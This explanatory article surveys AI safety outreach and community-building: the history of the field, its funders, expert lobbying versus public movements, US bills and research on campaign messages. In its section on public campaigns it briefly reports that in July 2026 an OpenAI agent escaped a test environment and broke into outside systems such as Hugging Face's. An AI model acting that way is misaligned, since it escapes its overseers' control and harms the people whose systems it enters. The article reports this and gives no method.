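# AI safety outreach and community-building, and whether one movement can hold the different kinds of work

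## What AI safety outreach is and who does it

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including the loss of human control over them. Outreach is any effort to bring the field's ideas to people who do not yet hold them. Examples include courses for young engineers, briefings for legislators, video series and marches on company headquarters. The people who do this work often disagree about which kinds of outreach help.

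AI safety outreach responds to a concern about the systems that several companies are trying to build, which would outperform people at most mental tasks. Engineers train such a system on large amounts of data rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They then test it, but no set of tests covers every situation the system will later meet. If a system were much more capable than its makers and pursued an aim they had not intended, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. People could also deliberately use a very capable system to do great damage, for example by designing a pathogen.

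The most extreme risk is existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The definition includes catastrophes that kill no one, such as a world in which people live comfortably but can never again change how machines run it.

AI ethics is a related tradition with its own people and institutions. Its researchers and advocates work on harms that AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance and unfair treatment, and many of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction.

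### The four kinds of work

People in the field commonly sort what they do into strategy, policy, technical work and movement-building.

Strategy work means studying which risks matter most, what is likely to happen and what should come first. A forecaster who estimates when AI systems will be able to do most office jobs is doing strategy work, because a funder can use the estimate to decide whether a ten-year research programme is worth starting. Policy work, which many in the field call governance, means designing and promoting laws, standards and company rules. The two overlap, and differ mostly in how specific the advice is. A strategist might conclude that governments ought to review the supply of advanced computer chips, and a policy analyst would work out which chips a government should stop a particular company from selling, and to which country.

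Technical work is research on making AI systems safe and on testing whether they are. An interpretability researcher, for instance, studies a model's inner workings to find out how it arrives at its answers. Movement-building, as people in the field loosely use the term, covers anything that helps others in the field succeed, such as recruiting, training, funding and spreading research. A typical job is running an eight-week machine learning course for newcomers, which involves finding teachers, advertising for students, managing the budget and checking afterwards what the students went on to do.

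The different kinds of AI safety work overlap. The same person may publish technical research, advise officials and give talks to student groups, and some people in the field see no benefit in separating strategy from policy.

The loose use of "movement-building" causes more trouble because it covers two activities with different audiences. Field-building is recruiting, training and connecting people who will do AI safety work as a profession. Movement-building in the stricter sense is organising members of the public to press governments or companies. BlueDot Impact does field-building by training people for AI safety careers and paying some of them to change jobs. PauseAI does movement-building by organising rallies for a halt to the most advanced AI development. Movement-building also needs more people, since thirty good researchers can make a year of field-building a success, but a rally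 of thirty people will not worry a senator.

A community that does all of this at once can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. Fragmentation happens when the community splits into groups that no longer cooperate or learn from one another, even if each still pursues its original goal. For example, protesters and laboratory researchers might stop attending each other's meetings and reading each other's work. Mission drift is a gradual change in what a group does that takes it away from its founding purpose. A group formed to prevent human extinction might find that its rallies fill up only when the speakers talk about electricity bills, and after three years they might talk about little else, without anyone having left or decided on the change. Guarding against one problem can cause the other, because welcoming every ally to keep a coalition together invites drift, while enforcing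 its purpose strictly drives people out.

### From a mailing list to the street

In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen traces the community back to the Extropians, a mailing list of the mid-1990s whose members were optimistic about AI and hoped that technology would free people from their biological and political limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who joined as a teenager, later became the best-known person warning about AI. Around 1998, though, he wrote in favour of "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible", meaning the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and transforms the world. By 2001 he was working on how to design a benevolent AI, but he never found an answer that seemed good enough. The list also included Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, and Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Yudkowsky's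 blog grew into LessWrong, an online forum about clear thinking, which in the 2010s was one of the few places where people discussed human-level AI as a serious prospect.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) took the argument beyond these forums, became a *New York Times* bestseller and helped to prompt the founding of OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a foundation with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most), and most of its funds come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It was sceptical at first, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a sharp critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. In 2016 the foundation made risks from advanced AI an official priority, and by Justen's figure it has since moved more than $530 million to the cause. Justen discloses working at a journalism centre that the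 foundation funds.

For most of this period, the field sought change through experts, officials and company staff, without public pressure, an approach its members call the inside game. Transformer, an online publication about AI, explained the reasoning in an April 2026 article, *The AI safety movement needs normies* (slang for ordinary people). Researchers feared that public attention might set off the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, that they wanted to prevent.

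The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023 brought the field to public attention. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Yudkowsky replied in *TIME* that a pause was too little and that such training should stop altogether. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, then published a one-sentence statement whose signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

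The sentence carried weight because of who signed it. The signatories included the heads of the three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible. The sentence mentions no law, deadline or company, which is probably why both people building the technology and people who wanted to stop it could sign.

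The publicity of 2023 changed who belonged to the field. In Justen's account, eminent scientists began supporting it, and its concerns grew beyond extinction to include job loss and AI-enabled concentrations of power. The publicity also provoked opposition. People in AI ethics asked why speculative dangers were getting the attention that present harms deserved. A new group of technology enthusiasts, the effective accelerationists, dismissed the dangers as fantasy and argued for faster development.

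The turn to the general public came two years later. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, and Soares went on tour to promote it. That same year a handful of activists in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against superintelligence. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices and said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a brief PauseAI protest had been too easy to ignore. In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares hosted Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI. This was a considerable change for people who, according to Transformer, had long treated persuading the public as a distraction.

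Protest crowds have grown, but they started very small. The Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in March 2026, which Trazzi organised, drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In October protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide action calling for a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November, according to Mills (2026), *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, a short news item that gives no basis for the number. Hundreds more joined a London march on 5 December, organised by the environmental group Extinction Rebellion and a newer campaign, Pull The Plug UK, to demand a halt to the expansion of data centres as well as controls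 on AI. Whether such a march belongs to the AI safety movement depends on how broadly the movement is defined.

### The main actors at the end of 2026

Much technical safety work happens inside the companies that build the most advanced systems, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their safety teams are small compared with the rest of their staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that the AI companies' safety staff might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Outside the companies, the British government's AI Security Institute tests new models, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research study how to control them. Policy groups include the Institute for Law & AI and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance.

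BlueDot Impact has grown the fastest of the field-builders. Its staff went from 6 to 20 in the six months to October 2026, and by then it had made more than 1,200 grants, most of them small.

Several kinds of organisation now address the public:

- MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute are older nonprofits that publish books, statements and open letters. The Future of Life Institute also pays people who make videos and other media about AI risk.
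- PauseAI, with branches in the United States and Britain, forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI is a smaller protest group that opposes superintelligence.
- The Frame Fellowship trains online creators for eight weeks to explain AI safety on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. The AI Risk Network, under the former television producer John Sherman, aims at the same audience.
- Humans First is a political advocacy group that tries to connect worries about AI with constituencies that already vote and organise.

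Leading the Future is a network of political action committees on the other side, with money from venture capitalists and AI executives. Transformer reported in April 2026 that the network had disclosed more than $75 million in donations and claimed $140 million.

### How large the field is

The most recent figures are for money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the work of a platform that is itself one of the smaller funders, covers thirteen sources of grants as of 1 November 2026. The seven that expect to give most are these:

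| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | The former Open Philanthropy; Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Adviser to major donors |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Swiss nonprofit with interests in AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
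| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Pool of more than a dozen donors that refuses money from major AI companies |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Fund of the investor Jaan Tallinn, which Moskovitz joined in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Shared grant rounds for several donors, new in 2026 |

The thirteen rows total about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total overstates AI safety funding. Coefficient's $1 billion covers all kinds of catastrophic risk, some grants are counted twice because one funder passes money to another, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area by November. But even with Coefficient held at its 2025 level, the 2026 forecasts add up to more than twice the 2025 total.

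Most of the money also comes from a few donors. Coefficient provided nearly three quarters of the 2025 total, and in 2026 Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round as well. These donors' views of protest or TikTok therefore strongly affect which kinds of outreach can pay salaries.

Counts of people are older and rougher. An informal tally from September 2025 found about 1,100 full-time staff at AI safety organisations, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 worked in technical research and 500 in other roles. The tally misses many university researchers who work on safety but don't label it as such. Published research suggests how many of these researchers there may be. AI safety papers made up 0.3% of papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 8.3% of those accepted so far in 2026, based on a language model's classification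 of titles and abstracts. Most of the recent safety papers have no visible link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder.

Public outreach employs only a small part of this workforce. Of the 1,100 people in the 2025 tally, 79 worked for groups classed as advocacy, including 20 at PauseAI.

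## Deciding whether to address specialists or the general public

An organiser with little money and few staff has to decide whom to talk to before deciding what to say. Specialists are a small audience of researchers who test models, officials who draft rules, legislators' advisers, and people inside AI companies who can delay a release. An organiser can reach them with a paper and a meeting, and can revise the advice a month later if the technology changes. The public is far larger and knows less about the details, but legislators who ignore enough voters can lose their seats, a risk they don't run by ignoring an expert.

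For most of its history the field chose specialists, with mixed results.

### What the inside game won and lost

The largest successes came close together. President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that included transparency rules for AI developers. Britain's AI Security Institute hired technical staff from the leading laboratories to test new models, and other countries set up similar institutes. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. The act included requirements that safety advocates inside regulatory bodies had argued for, such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. But Transformer reported in late 2025 that the Trump administration had rescinded Biden's order and that the EU was preparing to weaken the AI Act and delay its application.

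Biden's order was the easiest to undo, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature. The British institute has lasted better, probably because any government can use people who know how to test a model. Keeping a bill fairly light did little to protect it either. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to have safety plans, yearly outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. Several AI companies lobbied against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

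Some of the inside game's ideas survived the change in politics. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the federal government turned to opposing state AI rules and that international summits shifted their focus from safety to investment. It also finds an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. Safety researchers inside the companies have won large allocations of computing power. Critics suspect the companies of "safetywashing", or citing that research as a reason to trust them while building more powerful models just as fast.

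Specialists were also a difficult audience, and avoiding publicity had not made the field look trustworthy. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalled in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Seventeen prominent AI safety experts surveyed around 2024 complained most about their own community's theoretical arguments and its insularity, according to Transformer. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, thought the field had put too much into fundraising and back-room deals, which outsiders could hardly distinguish from a bid for power.

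In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and this did far more than lobbying to revive the inside game. Trump officials had spent months dismissing the security risks of AI and trying to block state safety laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that their statements and actions changed markedly after the announcement. By December the administration in effect required companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SI Force, a White House body, had also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Specialists had been developing ways to test models for years, so they had something to offer when officials wanted it. But these measures, like Biden's order, come from one administration, and the next could drop them.

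### Leicht's argument against a popular movement

Two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that the field was about to make a serious mistake. He objects to a plan in which organisers find people who already have misgivings about AI, teach them the safety arguments, bring them together in local groups and online, and present them to legislators as a body of voters. His main premise is that a shared commitment to a vague idea and a few specific demands holds such a group together, and that members judge their progress by the demands. If the leaders later change a demand, he argues, members feel betrayed and begin to quarrel.

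**Useful demands keep changing.** Leicht's examples are a pause at the level of GPT-4 and legal thresholds at 10^25 floating-point operations of training computation. He thinks a movement formed around either would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. The right rule changes with how competitive Chinese models are, how much computation developers use to train models and how much to run them, and which stage of training adds most to a model's abilities. The campaign for Britain to leave the EU could unite very different people behind one large demand. Leicht thinks AI safety has no demand that large, and that its modest requests, such as whistleblower protection, will not draw large crowds to protests.

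He is right that the details change quickly. Between June and December 2026, the best-known federal proposal changed its treatment of state laws, one of its central terms. But a movement can campaign for a regulator with the power to stop a dangerous model, and let the regulator's staff set the thresholds. PauseAI's demand for a halt, whatever its merits, is also about as large and simple as leaving the EU. Much of the Leave vote later regrouped behind Nigel Farage in a new party with new demands, so supporters can stay together after their first campaign ends, though that offers little reassurance to anyone who wants careful policy.

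No one can measure a fall in the risk of extinction from AI. Road-safety campaigners could count deaths, which helped them stay focused on their purpose as they moved from seat belts to car design to speed limits. Some apparent victories in AI safety might even make things worse. For example, if companies stopped releasing their strongest models and used them only internally, protesters might celebrate, but outsiders would lose the chance to examine those models.

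Experts cannot measure the risk either, but a few dozen of them can change course in response to a good argument more easily than ten thousand marchers can. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest, favours a movement. She told Transformer that the climate movement's many factions hold together because they agree on slowing and reversing global heating, and she wondered whether AI groups could ever agree on one goal. Climate campaigners can also track global temperature. The nearest equivalents for AI are laws and publicly reported incidents, but these are only loosely connected to the danger, so Leicht's objection stands.

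**A movement can be captured**, meaning that another cause or interest takes over its agenda. The arguments about losing control of AI are complicated, so Leicht expects organisers to recruit through job losses, the environment and anger at technology companies. Recruits still hold those concerns after they join, and because the concerns come with easier demands, the movement gradually shifts towards them. A legislator facing a crowd that wants "AI regulation" can then satisfy it with a law that does nothing about extinction. Leicht expects the 2028 presidential campaign to add to the pressure.

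Public concern about AI does drift towards other issues. In December 2025 a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, some of them concerning AI chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. These may be good laws, but they would not keep anyone in control of a superintelligent system. In November 2026 voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *A generative election* by Brian Merchant (2026), a journalist and critic of the industry. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Public anger has therefore focused on roughly the issues Leicht expected. It is still unclear whether that anger would take over an AI safety movement, because the movement has been too small to be worth taking over.

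If another cause captures the movement, the effect also depends on which cause it is. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers. The parties differed more over environmental harm. A movement that shifted its focus from human control to the environmental case against data centres could therefore lose Republicans it would otherwise have kept.

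Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the organised constituencies that show up will shape what it passes. In his view, if people worried about extinction stay away, other causes will shape the law without having to capture their movement. The same article cites a 2025 survey by Seismic in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Leicht would take that ranking as a reason to expect capture, while McCoy sees it as a reason to seek allies, because people whose concern ranks last need other people's votes.

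**Organised support looks manufactured.** Leicht's objection to organising support that already exists comes from a 2025 vote. Congress was considering a moratorium that would have blocked state AI laws, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Leicht credits popular opposition, which the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn brought to Washington. Senators believed the opposition was genuine, and the moratorium's supporters had no good answer to it. In Leicht's view, politicians care little about an anti-AI group's 5,000 votes but treat the group as a sign of a wider mood. If a foundation had paid to organise the opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have called it astroturf (paid-for support that passes as spontaneous), and senators might have discounted the genuine part as well. PauseAI had also campaigned against the moratorium, and Leicht thinks the moratorium's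 supporters did not exploit this only because PauseAI's role was so small compared with Bannon's.

The vote supports Leicht less than he supposes. It fits McCoy's claim equally well, because Bannon's followers are an organised constituency, though AI safety groups did not organise them. The demand was also only to leave the states alone, which people with quite different worries could support without agreeing on what the states should do.

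Opponents have made the accusation anyway. The investor Marc Andreessen has called efforts to communicate AI risk "propaganda" and blamed "unaccountable dark money". The charge is easy to make against a field with so few donors, but it applies to experts as well. Leicht himself reports that senior officials watch where AI safety money goes and dismiss much of the advice they can trace to its major funders, so avoiding the public is no defence. He also forecast that movement-building would make public support less influential, which has not happened so far. After a year of books, marches and paid video-makers, the proposals in Congress were stronger than before, although the marches were so small that this was a weak test of his forecast.

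Leicht expects opponents to hold every safety organisation responsible for a movement's worst moments, especially where the same donors fund both moderates and radicals. Research on how a confrontational wing helps or harms moderates (the radical flank effect) gives him some support, because moderates tend to benefit only if the public sees them as clearly separate from that wing. Legislators of both parties still took up safety bills in the autumn after the April 2026 arson attack on Sam Altman's house, though the attack may have harmed the field in other ways. Leicht would prefer narrow organisations that each speak for one constituency, such as young people or artists.

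### Whether people are unaware, unpersuaded or busy with other things

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) argues that most voters and politicians have never heard that AI could cause human extinction, let alone what preventing it would take. Alfour thinks the field has misunderstood this problem. Policy organisations act as if these people had heard the case and needed persuading, so they worry about looking respectable and avoid saying anything that sounds extreme. Alfour designed the Direct Institutional Plan of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk from superintelligence. ControlAI instead tells people about the risk directly, after getting their attention with advertisements for the public and cold emails for politicians.

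Experts had warned that politicians would not listen to talk of superintelligence and binding regulation, and some advised starting with current issues. That prediction was wrong, as ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 supported its campaign. This is a high rate, even though the politicians who answered its emails were probably more sympathetic than those who did not. It is less clear how much the support matters, since backing a campaign is far easier for a lawmaker than voting against the party line.

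Alfour's figures also don't quite support addressing the public, because ControlAI briefed politicians directly, as inside-game advocates always have, but changed what it told them. The field had often treated how frank to be and whom to be frank with as one decision, but they are separate.

Legislation stalled in Washington even though political leaders had heard the warnings about AI. In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about the existential risks of their companies' products. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected the warning, calling the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, while House Speaker Mike Johnson gave priority to other concerns, saying that Congress should "not smother American innovation".

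Many voters think AI is developing too quickly, but other issues seem to matter more to them when they vote. In the poll that Labow described, 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of voters said "too fast" in an earlier September poll, so the exact share depends on whom pollsters ask and how. But when Gallup asked about the midterm elections, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

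Public support for an issue is different from its salience, which is how important the public ranks it compared with other issues. When salience is low, a politician who sides with industry loses few votes and may gain a donor. Leading the Future says it aims to support candidates who favour a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who do not. Transformer argued that the AI safety community had left a vacuum by working behind closed doors, and that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals were filling it. The argument is plausible, but an organiser who accepts it still wouldn't know how to raise salience, or whether voters who started to care about AI would care about extinction.

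Social Change Lab has made the fullest case for a public movement on AI. Its 2025 report called most AI advocacy "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy", and argued that movements suit a fast and unpredictable technology because they can press companies and governments for the caution the public already wants. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an essay by the same group in Waging Nonviolence, listed five ingredients of a successful movement: a shared grievance, a trigger event, leaders with a story to tell, money and networks, and a political system open to change. It found several of these lacking for AI, and described people as "more infatuated with AI than fearful".

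The polls of 2026 have made that description out of date. Something like a trigger event also occurred in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face. On the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), though he had presumably drafted it earlier. No mass protest followed, and even PauseAI's rally four months later was modest. The essay partly anticipated this, since it holds that trigger events mostly amplify existing movements, and the movement was small in July.

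### How the bills in Congress changed

The 99 to 1 vote did not settle whether a federal law should override state laws, which is called preemption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it would override so much state law. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

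In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with five cosponsors, including Trahan. The sponsors sought outside audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and they still wanted uniform national standards to replace what they called a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

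At the start of December there were three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compared them:

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What is distinctive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Least prescriptive of the three | No binding federal safety standards |
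| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | No Republican backer |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government can limit how fast capabilities grow; developers are liable for harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions | Most measures start only after 18 months |

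The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth would in effect let the government forbid fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors. Such research is a central fear of people who worry about losing control of AI, and the bill addresses it even though that fear had no mass constituency behind it. McCoy had warned that AI safety's concerns would be left out if the field avoided ordinary politics. That warning was wrong about what legislators would propose, but nobody can judge yet whether it was right about what they will pass, because none of the three bills is law.

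Several developments between June and December could explain the stronger bills: the July break-in, the employees' warnings, and the Democrats' win in the midterm elections. No one can separate their effects with confidence, but the reasons legislators gave offer a clue. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, demanded a vote on their own testing bill, writing that incidents of "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts". Solender dated a burst of bipartisan efforts to the week after the employees spoke out. The best-supported explanation is therefore that events, together with specialists who spoke in public, led to the stronger bills. There is no comparable evidence that organised marchers changed a legislator's position.

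The bills have also lost Republican support as they have become stronger. Obernolte sponsored the July version of the FRONTIER Act but had not formally joined the December one, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the bills could fail without more Republican support. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US has said that AI must avoid a partisan split like the one over climate change "at all costs". Voters have not yet split that way. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, and 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle it well. Politicians may still divide them. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, reported that Democrats are using anxiety about AI to rally voters for 2028, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on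 AI*, wrote that the front-runners for president already differ clearly on the issue.

### When each choice is stronger

Specialists are the better audience when someone in authority already wants to act and needs to know how. For example, a good testing method would help a developer looking for a safety auditor before 31 December, but a rally would not. The same is true when the right demand will probably change within a year, or when the organiser has expertise but no real members. A group of six researchers with a grant can write an excellent briefing, but if it claims to speak for the public, it risks the accusation Leicht fears, that its popular support is fake.

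The public is the better audience when officials understand the danger and still prefer to do nothing, because another briefing will not change their incentives. Public pressure also suits simple, stable demands, and it helps most when opponents can outspend the field. It matters more for a law than for an executive order, since a law needs hundreds of legislators' votes and is harder for the next president to undo. Organisers need members who would turn up unpaid, preferably including some from both parties.

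Time also limits the choice of audience. British campaigners founded their committee against the slave trade in 1787 and won a ban on the trade in 1807, but abolishing slavery itself took about three more decades. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years cannot plan on that schedule. Their more promising options are to supply arguments to existing constituencies, brief legislators as frankly as ControlAI did, or help company insiders speak in public, as Anthropic and OpenAI employees did in September 2026.

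## Choosing and testing a message

After choosing an audience, an organiser has to decide which danger to mention first. A campaign for compulsory testing of AI models could open with human extinction, a teenager who confides in a chatbot, or an accountant who expects to lose their job to a machine. Researchers have tried messages like these on at least 30,000 people, and the results seem to conflict. Extinction comes last when people choose what would make them act, but a talk about extinction made people who were new to the subject more afraid.

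### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics think campaigners should not bring up extinction at all. Their distraction argument is that attention is limited, so every headline about a speculative catastrophe leaves less for AI systems that already reproduce racial bias or generate fake pornography. They add that this suits the technology companies. The editors of *Nature* made the argument in 2023, and *Big bang, low bar*, which disagrees with them, quotes their conclusion that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Britain's House of Lords also considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

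In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether people's concern shifts in this way. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with opening lines, about existential risk, about immediate harms or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

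People who read headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Their concern about immediate harms did not fall. In February, the headlines also raised the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, though the June experiment did not clearly confirm this.

One result favours the critics. In May, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they corrected for the few that would look real by chance among so many. The corrected p-value, which is roughly the chance of a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, was 0.051, just over the customary limit of 0.05. In the larger June experiment, readers of the existential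 headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher than the control group did, a difference that could easily have been chance.

Headlines about extinction therefore don't seem to make the public care less about bias or lost jobs, which is fairly reassuring for a campaign aimed at ordinary people. But the experiments leave much of the distraction argument untested, because ratings of concern don't measure how limited time and space are divided. A respondent can rate both dangers ten out of ten, but a newspaper has one front page and a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings. The Lords were worried about policymakers, and testing that worry would mean tracking how editors and legislators spend their time.

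### Which themes make people want to act

Talking about extinction may do no harm but still fail to recruit anyone. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

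They compared the messages by maximum difference scaling, a polling technique in which people see a few messages at a time and pick the strongest and the weakest. Suppose ten people see the same four messages and choose like this:

| Message about | Picked as strongest | Picked as weakest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 6 | 1 | (6 − 1) ÷ 10 = +0.5 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1) ÷ 10 = +0.2 |
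| Weapons | 0 | 3 | (0 − 3) ÷ 10 = −0.3 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | (1 − 5) ÷ 10 = −0.4 |

The simplest score, used here, is the number of votes for strongest minus the number for weakest, divided by the number of times people saw the message. In the real test, each person answered 15 questions with four randomly chosen messages in each, so the sample saw each message about 3,500 times. The forced choice is useful because people who rate messages one at a time tend to rate nearly all of them highly.

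It also means the scores only compare the messages with each other. They always add up to zero, so some message has to finish last. Ten people who would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages could produce the same table as ten people who never sign anything.

Jobs was the highest-scoring theme in the American test, and children came second. The three messages about children did about equally well, which suggests that the theme mattered more than the wording. Existential risk scored lowest overall. Most demographic groups ranked it last or second to last, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

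Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can greatly lower a theme's score. Mental health did poorly largely because respondents disliked a message about an AI that was a good therapist until it left the speaker unsure what was real. Without that message the theme's average was zero, so extinction might also have scored higher with three better messages. Jobs is not an easy theme to campaign on either. People in focus groups worried about their work but rarely connected this to politics, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

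Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. They argue that campaigns should open with jobs and children. Because they were testing an approach they promote, someone else needed to repeat the result.

Social Change Lab has repeated part of it, though the lab too favours a public movement. In March 2026 it ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about various AI harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the results as an index of willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index probably sets the highest-scoring theme at 100, in which case 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*,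 a funding appeal on Manifund, the lab's director promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately.

The message about jobs ranked first in the United States but well below the environmental message in Britain. The two publics may differ, but so did the lists of messages, because the US study by Trippenbach and colleagues did not include an environmental one. The message about extinction ranked last in both studies, which used different methods. Its low rank is probably the most reliable finding in this research, even though people with similar aims produced both results.

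The technology founder who wrote the forum post sees the same pattern in people's actions. About 300 people came to PauseAI's London protest in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town and stopped the project. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition takes far less time than joining a march.

### What an argument does to beliefs

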